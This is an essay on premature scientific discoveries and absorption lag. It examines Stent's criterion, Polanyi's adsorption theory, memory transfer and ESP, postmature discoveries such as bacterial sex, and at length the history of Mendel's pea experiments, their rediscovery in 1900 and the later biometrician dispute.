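# Premature discoveries and the time science takes to absorb new results

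## What makes a discovery premature

A premature discovery is a correct scientific result that the specialists of its time cannot connect with what they already accept, and so leave unused, sometimes for decades. The usual examples come from biology. Gregor Mendel reported his pea experiments in 1865, but biologists took them up only in 1900. Oswald Avery published evidence in 1944 that genes consist of DNA, and geneticists made little use of it until the early 1950s. Historians and sociologists of science study such cases partly to understand the absorption lag, the time between a result's publication and the point where other researchers build on it and teach it to newcomers.

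Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, defined the term in his 1972 article *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*. He took up the subject after a microbiologist wrote to complain that his history of molecular genetics left out Avery. Stent conceded the omission but answered that the field had not grown from Avery's proof, because the proof was premature. He then saw that this answer was a tautology if "premature" meant only that contemporaries ignored a result, since prematurity could not then explain why they ignored it.

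Stent proposed that a discovery is premature if no "series of simple logical steps" leads from its implications to canonical knowledge, meaning what specialists in a field generally accept at a given time. Because this criterion does not mention neglect, historians can check separately whether neglect follows from prematurity. A disconnected result that scientists took up at once would count against his proposal, as would a well-connected one that they ignored for thirty years.

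He also gave neglect a specific meaning. A result can lack appreciation, in his sense, even when everybody in the field has heard of it and many think it important, if nobody can do much with it or build on it. A finding is useful in a laboratory when it suggests the next experiment or rules out an explanation that people were taking seriously. A researcher who believes a finding but cannot see what would follow from it has no experiment to do next, and goes back to work on something else.

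### Polanyi's theory of adsorption

Stent took his physical science example from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian physical chemist who later became a philosopher. Polanyi worked on adsorption, the gathering of gas molecules on the surface of a solid, which is how the charcoal in a gas mask works. He wrote his doctoral thesis on it, according to a biography in HYLE, a journal for the philosophy of chemistry, and published a theory of it between 1914 and 1916. He assumed that the surface attracts each gas molecule with a force that depends only on the molecule's position and is unaffected by other molecules nearby.

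A good deal follows from that one assumption. Every point near the surface has a fixed "adsorption potential", the work that the attraction does in drawing gas there from far away. The gas collects in a film that can be many molecules deep, and where it has condensed to a liquid, the potential at the outer edge of the film is

$$\varepsilon = RT \ln\frac{p_s}{p}$$

where $R$ is the gas constant, $T$ the absolute temperature, $p$ the pressure of the surrounding gas and $p_s$ the pressure at which that gas would liquefy at that temperature with no surface to help it. A chemist can measure how much gas a lump of charcoal takes up at one temperature and plot the potential against the volume of the film. If Polanyi was right, the plot should stay the same at other temperatures, so one set of measurements predicts the others. This is a theory that could have failed a test, and Polanyi had strong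 experimental evidence for it.

Chemists rejected Polanyi's theory anyway. Physicists had just discovered the role of electrical forces in the structure of matter, and it seemed plain that the attraction between a gas and a solid must be electrical too. An electrical attraction would make the molecules affect one another. A charge in the surface pulls apart the charges inside a nearby molecule, and the distorted molecule then has its own field, which alters the pull on the next molecule out. Polanyi's deep film of independent molecules therefore looked impossible, and good measurements could not change that. The American chemist Irving Langmuir had meanwhile used the new theory of electron bonds to explain adsorption as a chemical attachment in a layer one molecule thick. In the early 1920s, according to HYLE, critics faulted Polanyi for not doing the same. The leading authorities found his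 theory ridiculous. By Stent's account, Polanyi believed that continuing to defend it would have ended his career if he had not published other work that they found easier to accept.

Quantum mechanics rescued the theory in 1930, when Polanyi and the physicist Fritz London explained adsorption by what physicists now call dispersion forces. The electrons in any molecule fluctuate, and the fluctuations in neighbouring molecules become correlated, which produces a weak attraction even between molecules that carry no charge. These attractions approximately add up, pair by pair, and a molecule in the middle does little to shield the one behind it, which is close to what Polanyi had assumed in 1914. A connecting result is a finding of this kind, which supplies the missing steps between a premature discovery and canonical knowledge.

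The dates fit Stent's account less well than he suggests. He puts the theory's rediscovery in the 1950s, but London's account of the forces, which supplied the missing step, was in print from 1930, about twenty years earlier. Stent explains those years by saying that the authorities had by then dismissed the theory so firmly as a crackpot idea that nobody re-examined it. That is plausible, but it attributes the later delay to the theory's reputation, and his criterion covers only the first sixteen years or so.

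### Why science might be right to ignore such results

Polanyi defended his critics. In a 1963 essay, which Stent quotes, he argued that this miscarriage of the scientific method could not have been avoided. In his view, scientists cannot do research together without a shared view of the nature of things, and they must presume that evidence against it is invalid. They have to disregard such evidence even when they cannot explain it, in the hope that it will turn out "false or irrelevant".

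Claims that contradict accepted science arrive all the time, most of them are wrong, and a field that investigated every one would have no time for anything else. Ernest Hook, a public health researcher at Berkeley who has done more than anyone to keep Stent's idea under discussion, takes the same position. Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, quotes Polanyi on the "cranks, frauds and bunglers" who would swamp the journals if editors let them. In a passage of the 1963 essay that Jones reproduces in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, Polanyi called the dangers of scientific authority "an unceasing menace to scientific progress" but still held that science could not do without that authority. He was annoyed by the pretence, which he found in Bertrand Russell, that science had replaced authority with observation.

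Polanyi's argument passes too quickly over a second drawback of the presumption against unorthodox claims, which is that it can protect errors the field has already accepted. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* sorts published findings by whether they are valid and whether the field has absorbed them. An invalid finding that the field has absorbed is worse than a valid one it ignores, because people keep putting money and effort into it. The paper's example is the belief that stress causes stomach ulcers. Hook counts Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's suggestion that a bacterium causes ulcers among the premature claims that proved right, and he thinks the early scepticism was defensible. Perhaps it was, but in this case the presumption that kept out cranks also kept an error in place. Polanyi's defence works best where the canon is mostly right and false leads greatly outnumber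 true ones. He gave no estimate of either, and both surely vary from one field to another.

### Memory transfer and extrasensory perception

If a discovery does not have to be neglected to count as premature, it can be judged premature without hindsight. Stent drew this conclusion himself and named two claims that he considered premature at the time.

The first was memory transfer. From about 1960, experimental psychologists reported that they could train an animal in a task, inject or feed an extract of its tissues to an untrained animal, and transfer some of the learning. Molecular biologists had recently shown that nucleic acids and proteins carry information, which suggested that such molecules might also store memories. The experiments proved hard to repeat, and Stent acknowledged that the results might be false. He was interested in why few neurophysiologists had bothered to check,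 since the result would have been very important if true. He argued that no series of reasonable inferences connected what they knew of the brain's organisation to memories encoded in molecules, so they could not have used the result even if it had been replicated.

Laboratories kept failing to reproduce the claims, and by the end of the 1970s the research had largely died out. In 2018 David Glanzman's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, did report that RNA from sea slugs sensitised by electric shocks made untrained slugs withdraw for longer when touched, but that is a change in a simple reflex, very different from the learned tasks in the 1960s reports. The neurophysiologists who stayed away seem to have missed very little. The case also shows that the word "discovery" is awkward here, because a claim can fully meet the criterion for prematurity and still be false.

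Stent's other example, extrasensory perception (ESP), came from a quarrel he overheard at Cold Spring Harbor in the summer of 1948. R. E. Roberts of the Carnegie Institution thought that science had not given ESP a fair hearing. He wanted to test whether a person's mind could make beams of molecules depart from chance, which might be more decisive than J. B. Rhine's card-guessing experiments. Salvador Luria, later a leading molecular biologist, replied that no scientist should even discuss such rubbish. He said that ESP contradicted elementary physical laws, and that other observers could not check it because only specially gifted people were supposed to have the ability. Roberts answered that musical genius is also rare and elusive, and that scientists have a duty to devise experiments to probe strange phenomena. Stent thought both men were right, and this bothered him for years.

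He found a solution in a book review by the philosopher C. West Churchman, who distinguished several ways of handling ESP. One can treat it as a question that experiments cannot settle, like the existence of God. One can reinterpret it as unconscious perception or fraud. Or one can take the claim literally and examine the evidence, as Roberts wanted. Churchman thought this last course futile because nobody had a hypothesis of how ESP could work, and without one nobody could say which observations only ESP would explain. His objection did not depend on the amount of evidence. Parapsychologists could fairly say that they had already met the standard, since critics had scrutinised their experiments harder than any others in psychology, and psychologists had accepted many other phenomena on weaker statistics.

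An observation favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If the hypothesis is "the subject has ESP", with no account of how ESP works, we cannot say how likely any particular run of card guesses would be, so a surprising run may favour ESP or may equally favour a leak in the procedure. Stent concluded that Roberts would have been ill-advised to do the experiment. It would have been scientific, but a positive result would have been premature until somebody connected ESP with, say, electromagnetic radiation and neurophysiology.

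This goes too far as a general rule. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found in 1911 that mercury loses all electrical resistance near absolute zero. Physicists accepted superconductivity some forty-six years before they had a satisfactory theory of it, because the effect appeared whenever anyone cooled the metal. Reliable repetition, which memory transfer and ESP both lacked, can apparently make up for a missing explanation. Disconnection also doesn't always lead to neglect. When Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures, the claim had no place in accepted physics, but Hook recounts that it received immense attention and that many laboratories tried to repeat the result. The prospect of cheap energy was reason enough to try, though nearly all of them failed.

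### Structures in the mind

Stent's deeper argument for why disconnected results go unused came from structuralism, a movement that had grown up in several disciplines over the previous two decades. Structuralists held that the mind never receives raw data but converts experience into patterns step by step, discarding at each step whatever does not belong to the pattern. Stent cited studies of vision in mammals, which had found that the brain works in roughly this way. On this view, data acquire meaning only when these conversions have made them fit a stronger structure already in the mind. Stent argued that for a scientist this structure is canonical knowledge, so data remain meaningless until somebody finds a way to convert them into a form that fits it.

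The structuralist argument is a respectable account of perception, but it wrongly implies that these claims were meaningless to the scientists who turned them down. The neurophysiologists who ignored memory transfer understood that it would be momentous if true. Luria understood ESP well enough to be angry about it. Polanyi's critics knew exactly what he was assuming, which is why they could tell that it clashed with electrical theory. It is enough to explain their response that they could see no way of using the claims and had good grounds for expecting them to be wrong. Stent's criterion does not need the structuralist argument and is probably stronger without it.

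### Other reasons for neglect

Eleven years before Stent, the sociologist Bernard Barber published a paper in *Science* on scientists' resistance to scientific discovery. In its subtitle, he complained that scholars had scrutinized this resistance far less than that of churches and ideologies. He attributed some of it to scientists' existing theories, religious beliefs and ideas about proper method, such as a dislike of mathematics or an excessive fondness for it. Other sources are social: scientists discount work by people of low standing or from outside the specialty, rival schools reject one another's results, and older scientists resist younger ones. The paper became a standard reference in the sociology of science, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (2004) reported in a letter that it had been cited 173 times.

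In *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and Lederberg treat Stent's disconnection as one cause among many. They list it with the obscurity of the discoverer or the place of publication, conflict with religious or political doctrine, and barriers between specialties. The psychologist Dean Simonton's explanation focused instead on the discoverers, great scientists whose abilities set them apart from their colleagues. *What's in a name?*, a study of a rediscovered idea in biochemistry, points out that this doesn't explain why others so often forget what these scientists found.

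Stent's correspondent thought that Avery had gone unrecognised because he was quiet and self-effacing. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff said much the same of Friedrich Miescher, who discovered DNA in 1869, some seventy-five years before its importance was generally appreciated. He described Miescher as "one of the quiet in the land" in an age without publicity machines. Stent thought modesty was the wrong explanation for the cases he discussed, and Polanyi's history supports him. Polanyi worked out his theory in Hungary, on the edge of the scientific world and without having heard of Langmuir's. Obscurity might explain the theory's early reception, but it fared no better after he moved to Germany, the centre of his field, and argued for it before the leading experts, including Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber.

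The more original part of Zuckerman and Lederberg's paper is about the opposite case, discoveries that came later than they could have, which they call "postmature". Such a discovery must, in retrospect, have been feasible with the methods of an earlier time, and scientists of that time must have been able to understand it and appreciate its implications. Linus Pauling, for instance, had been busy with other things, but he saw no reason why he could not have found the alpha helix, a basic shape of proteins, eleven years earlier "after a few hours of work".

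Zuckerman and Lederberg's main example is Lederberg's own discovery, made with Edward Tatum in 1946, that bacteria can exchange genes in a form of sex. They judge that the experiment was feasible in principle by 1908, when Browning had already used drug resistance as a marker in a different organism, with a negative result. Nobody tried it on bacteria because nobody expected to find anything. Ferdinand Cohn had classified bacteria in 1875 as "fission fungi", a name that implied they reproduce only by splitting. Robert Koch's pure-culture method of 1881 led bacteriologists to attribute any variation to contamination. Medical bacteriologists cared about disease, and geneticists preferred larger organisms in which they could see the products of a cross. Even Martinus Beijerinck in Delft, who knew plant hybridisation and had developed forerunners of the necessary selective techniques, accepted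 that bacteria only split.

The experiment was also risky. With the techniques of 1946, only about five per cent of strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* would have shown the effect, and a negative result would have proved nothing. Lederberg could take the risk because he was a medical student with no thesis to finish, and Tatum could because his laboratory had other projects running. Lederberg later helped to argue that the discovery was overdue. He is not a disinterested judge, though he and his collaborator on that argument checked his memories against documents of the period. They also admit that postmaturity is always conjecture. Unlike a premature result, an experiment that nobody did leaves no paper for a historian to find. Postmaturity also adds nothing to the absorption lag, which starts at publication, but it does show that a doctrine can delay a science even when nobody has rejected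 a paper.

### Objections to the criterion

Thirty years after Stent's article, *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* (Hook, 2002) collected responses to it from scientists, historians, sociologists and philosophers, including the chemist Glenn Seaborg, the physicist Charles Townes and the neurologist Oliver Sacks, along with a chapter by Stent himself. The contributors did not reach agreement on prematurity, as the historian Stephen Brush said in his endorsement of the book. Some of the chapter titles reflect this disagreement. Mary Jo Nye asks "How Premature?" of Polanyi's adsorption theory, and Nathaniel Comfort, writing on the geneticist Barbara McClintock, offers a choice between a premature discovery and a stillborn theory.

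The most familiar criticism of the concept is that it depends on hindsight. Zuckerman and Lederberg hold, against Stent, that one can recognise prematurity only by looking back. Schaffer, a historian of science, goes further and calls discovery itself a label that research communities apply in retrospect to events they have come to prize. The sociologist Mulkay likewise describes discovery as something that people project backwards. These criticisms echo Herbert Butterfield's old charge, quoted by Hull (1979), that "Whig" historians "praise revolutions provided they have been successful". A list of premature discoveries inevitably includes only claims that were later vindicated. It leaves out the disconnected claims that stayed wrong, which makes neglected claims as a group look better than they were.

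The best reply is to separate two judgements that Stent treated as one. One can settle whether a claim connected with accepted knowledge in 1914 from the textbooks and papers of that year, but one learns later whether it was a discovery, and so true. Hook in effect makes this separation when he rewords the definition to cover any "scientific claim or hypothesis". The drawback is that judging a claim premature in the present does not show that it has merit, because a crank's claim can fit the definition as well as a neglected genius's.

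The words "simple" and "canonical" are harder to defend. Nobody has said how many steps are too many, or how large a step may be. Polanyi built his theory within classical thermodynamics, using attractions like those Johannes van der Waals had proposed in the 1870s, so it was well connected to that body of knowledge. It was disconnected only from the electrical theory of matter, which was newer. Which of the two was canonical in 1916 depends on whom one asks. A historian can reduce the vagueness by specifying the date, the group of specialists and the missing step, which also makes the explanation testable. If a missing step was the obstacle, use of the result should pick up soon after the connecting result appears, and more evidence or publicity before then should have made little difference. In Polanyi's case, more evidence or publicity did make little difference before the connecting result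 appeared, but use of the theory did not pick up soon afterward.

A result may also be easy for one group of scientists to connect to what they know, but not for the group that would have to use it. Hook adds the words "in a field" to the definition for this reason, and notes that microbiologists, protein chemists and geneticists each reacted differently to Avery's evidence. Another of his cases is Ida Noddack, who suggested in 1934 that Enrico Fermi's group might have split the atomic nucleus when they thought they had made new heavy elements. She was right that this was possible, but she was ignored. Most scientists work in specialties so narrow that even a dramatic claim in a neighboring field doesn't concern them. The criterion still holds if it allows for these differences, but it covers less. Applying it then means asking which scientists could have connected the result to what they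 knew, and whether they ever read it.

### Four parts of the lag

The rival explanations conflict less than they seem to, since they mostly cover different stages of the same delay. A result may first go unread because it appeared in an obscure journal or its author was unknown, and a more prominent paper can end this stage. It may also have to wait for a connecting result. Stent's explanation covers this wait, which publicity can't shorten. Verification takes more time, as others repeat the experiment or check the argument. Memory transfer never passed this stage. The remaining time is spent persuading most specialists to treat the result as correct (acceptance) and then to use and teach it (integration). The elders and rival schools Barber described cause delay mainly at these last two stages.

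The parts can overlap, and a historian will often have to guess where one ends. For Polanyi the division is fairly clear. Scientists read his theory soon after he reached Germany, and he had evidence from the start. But quantum mechanics did not supply the missing step until 1930, and it was the 1950s before chemists reconsidered a theory their teachers had taught them to laugh at.

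## Mendel's pea experiments, 1865 to 1900

Zuckerman and Lederberg call Gregor Mendel's work the best-known premature discovery, and historians have argued about it for more than a century. Mendel was an Augustinian friar in Brno, then the Austrian town of Brünn. He had studied natural science at the University of Vienna, taught in a local school and belonged to the town's scientific and agricultural societies, so he was not the lonely amateur of legend. He read his results to the Brno natural history society in February and March 1865, and the society printed them in its proceedings the following year.

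### The experiment

Mendel wanted a law for what happens to the descendants of hybrids, and he thought nobody had yet counted them properly. He chose the garden pea because its flower fertilises itself while still closed, so stray pollen rarely gets in. *Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel* (Abbott and Fairbanks, 2016) is a full translation of his paper and the source of the counts here. He started with 34 varieties, grew them for two years to check that offspring matched their parents, and kept 22. To cross two plants, he opened an unripe bud, pulled out the stamens with forceps and dusted the stigma with pollen from the other plant. He followed seven characters that came in two sharply distinct forms and left out any that differed only by degrees.

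When Mendel crossed a round-seeded line with a wrinkled-seeded one, all the hybrid seeds were round, whichever parent supplied the pollen. He called the round form dominant and the wrinkled form recessive. He then grew the hybrids and let them fertilise themselves, and wrinkled seeds reappeared. The 253 hybrid plants produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. For seed colour, where yellow is dominant over green, 258 plants produced 6,022 yellow seeds and 2,001 green ones, a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The ratios for the other five traits were between 2.82 and 3.16 to 1.

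Mendel next sowed the round seeds. Of the 565 plants that grew from them, 193 bore only round seeds, while 372 bore both round and wrinkled seeds, again at about three to one. Although the round seeds looked alike, roughly a third would breed true and two thirds were hybrids like their parents. The 3 to 1 ratio of round to wrinkled seeds was therefore a 1 to 2 to 1 ratio of true-breeding round seeds, hybrids, and true-breeding wrinkled seeds.

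Paired hereditary units explain both ratios. Suppose that each plant has two units for seed shape, one from each parent, and passes on one of them at random. Write $A$ for the round unit and $a$ for the wrinkled one. A hybrid is $Aa$, so half its egg cells carry $A$ and half carry $a$, and the same goes for its pollen. If egg and pollen meet by chance, the offspring are

$$\left(\tfrac12 A+\tfrac12 a\right)^2=\tfrac14 AA+\tfrac12 Aa+\tfrac14 aa$$

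Three quarters of the seeds should have at least one $A$ and look round, and two thirds of those should be hybrids. Three quarters of 7,324 seeds is 5,493. Mendel counted 19 fewer round seeds than that, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of up to about 37.

Mendel also tested the explanation with a different kind of cross. He crossed a round, yellow-seeded line with a wrinkled, green-seeded line, then fertilized the hybrids with pollen from the wrinkled green line. That pollen carries only recessive units, so the seeds show which units were in the hybrid's egg cells. If the hybrid makes every combination equally often, four types of seed should appear in equal numbers. Mendel got 31 round yellow, 26 round green, 27 wrinkled yellow and 26 wrinkled green. This is better evidence than the famous ratio because he had predicted the result.

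### Who read the paper

The journal was minor, but it had over 300 subscribers and exchanges with other institutions, according to Gliboff (2015) in *The Mendelian and Non-Mendelian Origins of Genetics*, and the major European research libraries had copies. Mendel ordered 40 reprints, and scholars have traced 12 of them, according to *The “Lost” Paper of Gregor Mendel*, a piece from the American Society for Cell Biology. The same piece repeats the story that an uncut reprint was found in Charles Darwin's library. This appears to be a myth, since Fairbanks (2019) concludes in *Mendel and Darwin* that Darwin knew nothing of Mendel.

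By 1968 historians had found eleven references to Mendel's paper from before 1900, and they have found more since. The botanist Hermann Hoffmann quoted parts of it in an 1869 book on species and varieties. Johann Nepomuk Bayer, a railway official and botanist with ties to the Brno society, attacked it the same year. Mielewczik, Moll-Mielewczik and colleagues found his comment in a passage on bramble hybrids in a guide for botanical excursions (*Some Oddities on the Early Origins and Inspirations of Mendel's Experiments*, 2022). Bayer wrote that people who claimed to recognise the "dominating" parent of a hybrid deserved the greatest mistrust.

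In *Gregor Mendel & his Precursors*, Zirkle (1951) counted fifteen mentions of Mendel in Wilhelm Focke's handbook of plant hybrids (1881). Focke thought the pea results were much like those of the English breeder Thomas Knight, and added that Mendel "believed" he had found constant numerical relationships. This was a faint endorsement, but Focke's book helped three botanists rediscover Mendel's paper in 1900. Hoffmann, Bayer and Focke all cited Mendel for his results on hybrids, but none of them took up his explanation.

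Mendel's best-qualified reader was Carl Nägeli, professor of botany in Munich and the leading authority on natural hybrids. Mendel sent him a reprint on New Year's Eve 1866, and they wrote to each other until 1873. Much of the correspondence concerned hawkweeds, Nägeli's speciality, which Mendel was trying to cross. His hybrids bred true instead of splitting into parental forms as the pea hybrids had. Botanists learned why only in 1904, when Carl Ostenfeld found that hawkweeds mostly make seeds without fertilisation, so the offspring are clones of the mother.

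*The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics* (van Dijk and Ellis, 2016) rejects the usual account that Nägeli pushed Mendel into working on hawkweeds and that the work was a failed attempt to confirm the pea results. Mendel had begun crossing hawkweeds before he wrote to Nägeli. His pea paper had already set apart hybrids that breed true as "an essential difference", important because they could become new species, and he seems to have picked hawkweeds in the hope of finding some. Van Dijk and Ellis suspect that a page is missing from his first letter to Nägeli, which would explain why a passage about checking the pea results runs straight into his plans for hawkweeds. Nobody has found such a page, but their case is good without it.

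Whatever Mendel intended, his work on hawkweeds did not help persuade other botanists of his pea law. His only other paper on hybrids, which he read in 1869, showed hawkweed hybrids behaving in the opposite way to pea hybrids. He had also crossed stocks, maize and four o'clocks, and he told Nägeli in July 1870 that their hybrids behaved "exactly like those of *Pisum*", the pea. His law needed this confirmation in other species, but the letter remained private until 1905, twenty-one years after his death. His duties as abbot had ended his experiments in the early 1870s, and Nägeli's large 1884 book on heredity and evolution did not mention him.

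### Why nobody built on it

Stent gave two reasons for the neglect of Mendel's work. Anatomists and physiologists of the 1860s knew of nothing in the cell that could correspond to separate hereditary units, and biologists were not used to statistical argument. He pointed out that both obstacles had gone by the end of the century, because microscopists had described chromosomes and how they divide, and biologists had begun to use statistics routinely.

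Biologists' unfamiliarity with statistics may partly explain why they neglected Mendel's paper. Olby (1997), in *Mendel, Mendelism and Genetics*, notes that Darwin crossed normal snapdragons with a form that has abnormally symmetrical flowers, and counted 88 normal plants and 37 abnormal ones in the second generation. Darwin interpreted this as the effect of two hereditary tendencies of different strength. As late as 1899, the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries had 3,167 yellow maize seeds and 1,092 white ones, a ratio of 2.90 to 1, and remarked only that the hybrids could reproduce both parental types. Neither man needed advanced statistics to calculate the ratio, but both lacked a theory that made it interesting. Statistical skill did not ensure acceptance either, since the fiercest critics of Mendel's paper, once it became famous, were the best statisticians in biology.

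The argument that biologists first needed to know more about cell structure is weaker. They had seen sperm and egg nuclei unite by the 1870s, and during the 1880s they worked out much of what chromosomes do when germ cells form. If this was the knowledge they lacked, somebody should have picked up Mendel's paper around 1890. Not all of the early Mendelians used it, either. One of the rediscoverers, the German botanist Carl Correns, placed paired units in the cell nucleus. Another, the Austrian Erich von Tschermak, avoided the question of whether the units physically existed for several years. William Bateson, Mendel's champion in Britain, resisted the chromosome theory for much longer. Cell biology made Mendel's results easier to believe, but people evidently could work with his ratios without it.

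Stent was right to reject obscurity as the main reason Mendel's paper was neglected. Obscurity explains why Darwin never saw it, but Nägeli, Hoffmann, Bayer and Focke did see it and still made little of it. Correns provides even stronger evidence. According to research that Gliboff cites, he seems to have read the paper in 1896 without making much of it, four years before he publicized it.

Gliboff's own explanation is that botanists knew too many counterexamples. Wilhelm Rimpau crossed wheat, rye, barley and oats on a large scale and sometimes saw dominance and the return of parental forms, but not regularly enough to call them rules. Other breeders reported hybrids that stayed intermediate, hybrids that bred true, and animals that always took after the father. In a bean cross of Mendel's own, white flowers appeared in one plant out of 31 instead of the expected one in four. A hybridist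 who knew this literature could accept every number in the pea paper and still think its rules applied only to peas. This obstacle differs from Stent's because hybridists could easily connect the result to what they already knew, but had reason from that knowledge not to expect much from it.

In 1979 the historian Robert Olby and the sociologist Augustine Brannigan questioned whether Mendel had set out to explain heredity at all. Bishop (2026), in *Mendel's Opposition to Evolution and to Darwin*, quotes Olby's claim that the laws of inheritance mattered to Mendel only as they bore on "the evolutionary role of hybrids". The title and stated aim of Mendel's paper are both about hybrids. His notation also supports this reading. He wrote the second generation as $A + 2Aa + a$, where a geneticist would write $AA + 2Aa + aa$, and he said that only the differing elements separate when germ cells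 form. Olby argues that if Mendel had pictured two units in every plant, he would have made the like ones separate too, because otherwise their number would increase with each fertilisation.

Olby seems to be right on that last point, so the paired units are partly the work of later readers. Mendel explained the ratios by the kinds of egg and pollen cell, which are enough to produce them. He was still interested in heredity. He used his law to explain why garden flowers vary so much, and van Dijk and Ellis point to letters describing his tests of whether a single pollen grain is enough to fertilise an egg, a question of no special interest to someone who cared only about new species. Newspaper reports from 1861, which van Dijk and colleagues (2018) brought into the discussion, suggest that he was first interested in better vegetables and then moved towards inheritance.

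How readers understood Mendel's work matters more here than what he privately believed, and the citations support Olby and Brannigan on this point. The people who read him before 1900 were interested in hybrids, and as work on that subject the paper was competent and rather narrow. Those who wanted a general theory of heredity, Darwin above all, mostly did not know the paper existed. Nägeli was interested in both subjects. Stent's account explains his silence better than any other reader's, because he had the paper, Mendel's help and a theory of his own that could not accommodate discrete units.

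### Three rediscoveries in one year

De Vries submitted his announcement to the journal of the German Botanical Society on 14 March 1900. Correns followed on 24 April and Tschermak on 2 June. Müller-Wille (2018), in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity*, shows how little they agreed on what they had rediscovered. De Vries said that he had established two general laws, which Mendel had proved only for peas. These were a law of dominance and a law of segregation, which says that a hybrid's two characters separate when its egg and pollen cells form. Correns replied that Mendel had stated one law, about egg and pollen cells, and that the law of dominance was de Vries's invention. Tschermak thought Mendel had shown that characters differ in their "valency", or hereditary strength. He had repeated Mendel's cross of a hybrid with the recessive parent in only two cases, and got ratios of 1.2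 to 1 and 1.75 to 1, where Mendel's theory requires equal numbers.

The three announcements, made in under three months, were not independent, which makes them weaker evidence that the time was ripe. All three men found Mendel through the same small literature on hybrids, and de Vries's paper prompted Correns to publish. In a passage reproduced in *Johann Gregor Mendel* (De Castro, 2016), Correns wrote, "I thought that I had found something new," but then granted that Mendel had given the same explanation in the 1860s. De Vries claimed to have found the laws before he read Mendel. Kottler (1979), in *Hugo de Vries and the rediscovery of Mendel's laws*, observed that de Vries had published second-generation ratios of two thirds to one third and of 80 to 20 per cent in 1897, and that by 1900 he gave both as 3 to 1. Tschermak had more help from his brother Armin, a physiologist, than he acknowledged,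 and Mielewczik and colleagues conclude that the rediscovery was less parallel than the traditional account suggests.

Correns also had a motive for giving Mendel generous credit. De Vries had published before him, but Correns could use Mendel's paper to show that de Vries wasn't first either. Brannigan argued that this priority dispute led biologists to treat a paper on hybrids as the discovery of the laws of heredity. That may explain how Mendel got the credit, but it hardly explains why his laws then worked so well.

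The coincidence does show that by the late 1890s several botanists were crossing plants that differed in one or two clear characters, counting the offspring, and seeing the ratio in their own gardens. A reader in 1866 had to trust Mendel's results or spend years growing peas to check them, whereas Correns could compare the paper with results he already had. It is much less certain that any of them would have reached the explanation without Mendel.

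### The dispute after 1900

The paper now had plenty of readers, and many of them thought it was wrong, or at best unimportant. Its main opponents were the biometricians, a British school led by Karl Pearson and the zoologist Raphael Weldon, who studied heredity by measuring whole populations. Most of what they measured, such as human height, varies smoothly. Like Francis Galton, they believed that an individual inherits from all its ancestors, in shares that shrink with each generation back. In Mendel's scheme, traits came in sharp alternatives, and only the units in the two parents mattered.

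In his 1902 critique, Weldon granted that Mendel had reported his peas fairly but denied that the results applied much more widely. He pointed out that real peas come in shades between green and yellow, and he searched the older literature for exceptions. The breeder Johann von Fischer had found that young rats always take their father's coat colour, while another breeder, H. Crampe, had found that they always take the wild parent's, whichever sex it is. Bateson replied with a book the same year. He argued that Crampe had seen dominance, since the wild colour was dominant, and he mostly made fun of von Fischer.

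Mendelians usually responded to an exception by altering the theory. When Correns found that some characters in stocks were inherited together, he dropped Mendel's rule that different characters are inherited independently and proposed that some units are coupled. Others added units that mask the effects of other units. According to Gliboff, Weldon set out to refute Mendel but ended up complaining that Bateson was no longer a proper Mendelian. Weldon had reason to complain, because a theory that its supporters can always adjust may explain nothing. Mendelism avoided this problem because each adjustment implied definite ratios in further crosses, which anyone with a garden could check.

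Weldon also found Mendel's counts suspiciously close to the numbers Mendel expected, a suspicion that the statistician Ronald Fisher made famous in 1936. For five characters, Mendel tested whether a dominant plant was pure by sowing ten of its seeds. A hybrid has a chance of $(3/4)^{10}$, nearly 6 per cent, of producing ten dominant offspring and so passing for pure. Mendel should therefore have classed about 378 of the 600 plants as hybrids. He reported 399, almost exactly the two thirds expected if the test never failed. The difference between 378 and 399 could be luck, but Fisher found the whole set of counts too close to expectation. People still argue about Mendel's honesty, but his laws do not depend on it because others have repeated the crosses many times.

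Soon after the rediscovery, biologists linked Mendel's units to chromosomes. In 1902 and 1903 Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri pointed out that chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent, and that the pairs separate when germ cells form, just as Mendelian units must. Units on the same chromosome should tend to be inherited together, which accounted for Correns's coupling. Thomas Hunt Morgan, an American embryologist, doubted both Mendelism and the chromosome theory but later became a leading advocate of both, as Allen describes in *Mendelian Genetics and Postgenomics*. In 1910 a white-eyed male appeared among his fruit flies, and the trait was inherited with the sex chromosome. By 1915 Morgan and his students had published a textbook with maps of the units, by then called genes, along each chromosome.

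The remaining problem was smooth variation, as in height. Mendel had already suggested a solution when he tried to explain the puzzling flower colours of his beans. If flower colour depends on two independent units, he wrote, one plant in 16 should have pure white flowers, and if it depends on three, one in 64, with a range of shades among the rest. The same arithmetic works for height. If each of $n$ pairs of units adds a little, the second generation falls into $2n+1$ classes. Their proportions are 1:2:1 for one pair and 1:4:6:4:1 for two. With ten pairs and some variation from soil and weather, the result would be indistinguishable from a smooth bell curve.

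Pearson knew this, but thought that Mendelism gave the wrong resemblance between relatives. In 1904 he worked out that with complete dominance the correlation between parent and child should be one third, and for human height he had measured about one half. Fisher's paper of 1918 resolved the conflict. He split the variation $V$ in a population into parts, one of which, $V_A$, comes from the average effect of each unit taken singly. With random mating the correlation is

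$$r=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{V_A}{V}$$

If dominance is complete and both forms of each unit are equally common, $V_A/V$ is two thirds, which gives Pearson's correlation of one third. Without dominance, and with little influence from the environment, the ratio approaches one and the correlation approaches one half. The tendency of tall people to marry each other raises the correlation further. The biometricians' measurements were therefore what one should expect if height depends on many Mendelian units. Fisher had first sent the paper to the Royal Society of London in 1916. Neither referee, Pearson or the Mendelian Reginald Punnett, was enthusiastic, and the paper appeared two years later in Edinburgh.

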